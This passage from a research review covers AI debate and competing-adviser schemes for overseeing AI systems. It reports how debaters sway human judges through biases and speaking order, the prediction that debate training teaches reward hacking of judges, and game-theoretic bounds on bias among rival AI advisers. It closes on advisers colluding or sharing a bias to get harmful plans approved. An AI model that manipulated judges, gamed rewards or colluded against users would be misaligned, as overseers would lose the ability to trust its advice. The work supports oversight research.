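Theoretical work by Voudouris and others, which Carro and colleagues cite, suggests that diverse juries could make a judge's systematic errors harder to exploit. The experiments offer some support. When similar judges deliberated, those in the minority switched to the majority's view more often when they were right than when they were wrong. On diverse panels, minority judges switched more often when they were wrong.

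*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debaters can deliberately exploit judges' biases. In the study, 369 people each read one debate about a detective story. One side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, one side used one of four tactics: anchoring the judge on an early impression, making its argument longer, using fallacies or using jargon.

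These tactics moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for individual tactics ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant. The typical effect may be smaller, because Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges.

Speaking order mattered more than rhetoric. People identified the culprit 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The average, 52%, is little better than chance. The study had no group that judged without a debate, so its results don't show whether debate helped. Recognising the tactics may offer some protection, since people who correctly identified the manipulative side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else.

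In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), taking turns favoured the second speaker instead, so designers can't correct for order with a fixed adjustment. Carro and colleagues also had both debaters write at the same time, then swapped the order of their arguments. The models tended to prefer defending positions that suited the judge's persona over those that matched their own prior beliefs. If debaters can choose their sides, both may therefore choose the one that the judge already favours.

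None of these studies trained debaters to win, and training might make them better at exploiting judges. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that debate reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a weaker AI rates a stronger one's work. But the paper predicts that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. Pointing out mistakes or exploiting blind spots seemed much easier to learn than convincing a judge of the true solution.

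### Advisers with competing aims

Debaters want only to win, but AIs from rival companies may want to influence what the user does. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which a user with several such advisers does almost as well as with one perfectly aligned adviser. As in Bayesian persuasion, the advisers first commit to rules for their conversations with the user. The user knows these rules, talks to every adviser and then acts.

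The main condition is that some weighted mix of the advisers' utilities is close to the user's own. For every action a and state of the world y,

|Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε.

Here u is the user's utility, Uᵢ is adviser i's utility, the weights wᵢ are at least 0 and add up to 1, and c is a constant. All utilities lie between 0 and 1.

In a constructed version of the paper's medical example, a doctor must prescribe one of two drugs, and each manufacturer provides an AI adviser. Each AI values the patient's health as the doctor does, but gains an extra 0.2 if the doctor prescribes its company's drug. An equally weighted average of the two AIs' utilities adds 0.1 to both drugs, so it favours neither. The average therefore matches the doctor's aims exactly (ε = 0), although both advisers are biased.

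For a fully rational user, the argument assumes that an honest adviser could give the user enough information to identify the best action.

1. In a Nash equilibrium, no adviser can gain by switching to complete honesty, so each gets at least as much as it would after switching.
2. Whichever adviser switched, the user would learn the same best action. The advisers' weighted average payoff is therefore also at least as high as it would be under honesty.
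3. This average is within ε of the user's utility, apart from the constant. The user therefore loses at most 2ε compared with having a perfectly aligned adviser.

The user doesn't need to know the weights, and the result holds in every Nash equilibrium.

Collina and colleagues also consider a user who honestly reports their current estimates in every round and then makes a logit choice. An aligned adviser only has to help this user learn roughly how good each action is. The user may lose up to a further log(n)/β, where n is the number of actions. With two actions, this bound is 0.07 if β = 10. If β = 1, it is 0.69, which leaves almost no guarantee on a scale from 0 to 1.

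The user's imperfect estimates may also cause some loss. The bound on this loss assumes that the user's information and the advisers' information are substitutes, meaning roughly that each becomes less useful once the other is known. It includes the term exp(40βζ^(1/3)) − 1, where ζ is the remaining disagreement between the user and an honest adviser. With β = 10, two actions and a 1% chance of failing to agree, the formula requires more than 10^24 rounds of conversation to reduce this term to about 0.1. In principle, competition still helps when the user's choices are noisy, but the theorem gives no useful guarantee for conversations of realistic length.

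In a third version, the user tries out every adviser and then works only with the best one. The user again loses at most 2ε, and the result doesn't need the assumptions about what they can learn, but they must be able to measure how well each adviser serves them. Wen and colleagues' evaluators often approved wrong answers, and users like them would reward advisers for seeming helpful. All three versions also assume that the user knows the advisers' rules and has accurate prior beliefs, so none covers a user with a false world model.

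Collina and colleagues tested the weighted-mix condition with 100 AI advisers, which they created by rewording a prompt. The best mix matched people's average film ratings with about 71% less squared error than the best single adviser. For ethical judgements the reduction was about 52%, although another AI prompt stood in for the human. A simple average did worse than the best single adviser on films, so the weights matter. These tests support the condition, but they don't show whether real AI companies would behave as the equilibrium predicts.

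### Reaching agreement with a calibrated person

If the AI and the person share a goal, they can exchange estimates until they agree. The original theory, by Robert Aumann and later Scott Aaronson, requires two ideal Bayesians with the same prior beliefs. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) requires only calibration, meaning that when a person says something is 70% likely, it happens about 70% of the time, including when we group cases by what the AI has just said. The AI gives an estimate, the person agrees or gives a different one, and they continue until the two are close. Calibration is much easier to achieve than perfect Bayesian reasoning, and we can check for it using a person's past predictions. But systematically overconfident people don't meet this condition, and Rahman and colleagues found such overconfidence in their participants, particularly at confidence levels above 80%.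 Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy. If two people each see a different one of two coins and want to know whether the coins match, both say 50% and agree at once, although together they have the answer. The condition that their information be substitutes excludes such cases.

### Collusion and shared bias

Advisers might collude instead of competing. Within a single debate they gain nothing by colluding, because one side's win is the other's loss. But two copies of a model may share a goal besides winning, such as getting a harmful plan approved. AISI lists preventing collusion as an open problem and warns that AIs may coordinate in unfamiliar ways that are harder to detect.

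In Collina and colleagues' equilibrium, no adviser can gain by changing its behaviour alone, but several might gain by changing together. Under the weighted-mix condition, a joint plan that benefits every adviser raises their weighted average payoff, so the user can lose at most 2ε. This limit can fail if advisers can pay each other. Suppose the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and a plan lowers the first adviser's payoff by 0.2 and raises the second's by 0.8. The user loses 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.1, but the second adviser gains enough to pay the first more than the 0.2 it loses.

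Shared bias is probably harder to deal with, because it requires no coordination. Suppose the doctor can also prescribe nothing, and every adviser gains 0.2 from any prescription because sales help the whole industry. Every weighted mix then favours drugs by 0.2. The smallest possible ε is 0.1, so the guarantee allows a loss of 0.2 however many advisers the doctor consults. If a patient would do slightly better without treatment, no adviser has a reason to mention it. AIs trained on similar human ratings could similarly share a bias towards seeking approval.

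A debate can miss a flaw that neither debater notices. As with pooled human ratings, a second critic adds little if it shares the first one's blind spots. Rahman et al. and Carro et al. each used one model for both debaters, so the debaters probably shared blind spots. AISI also asks what "independent" should mean when an oversight method relies on independent models.
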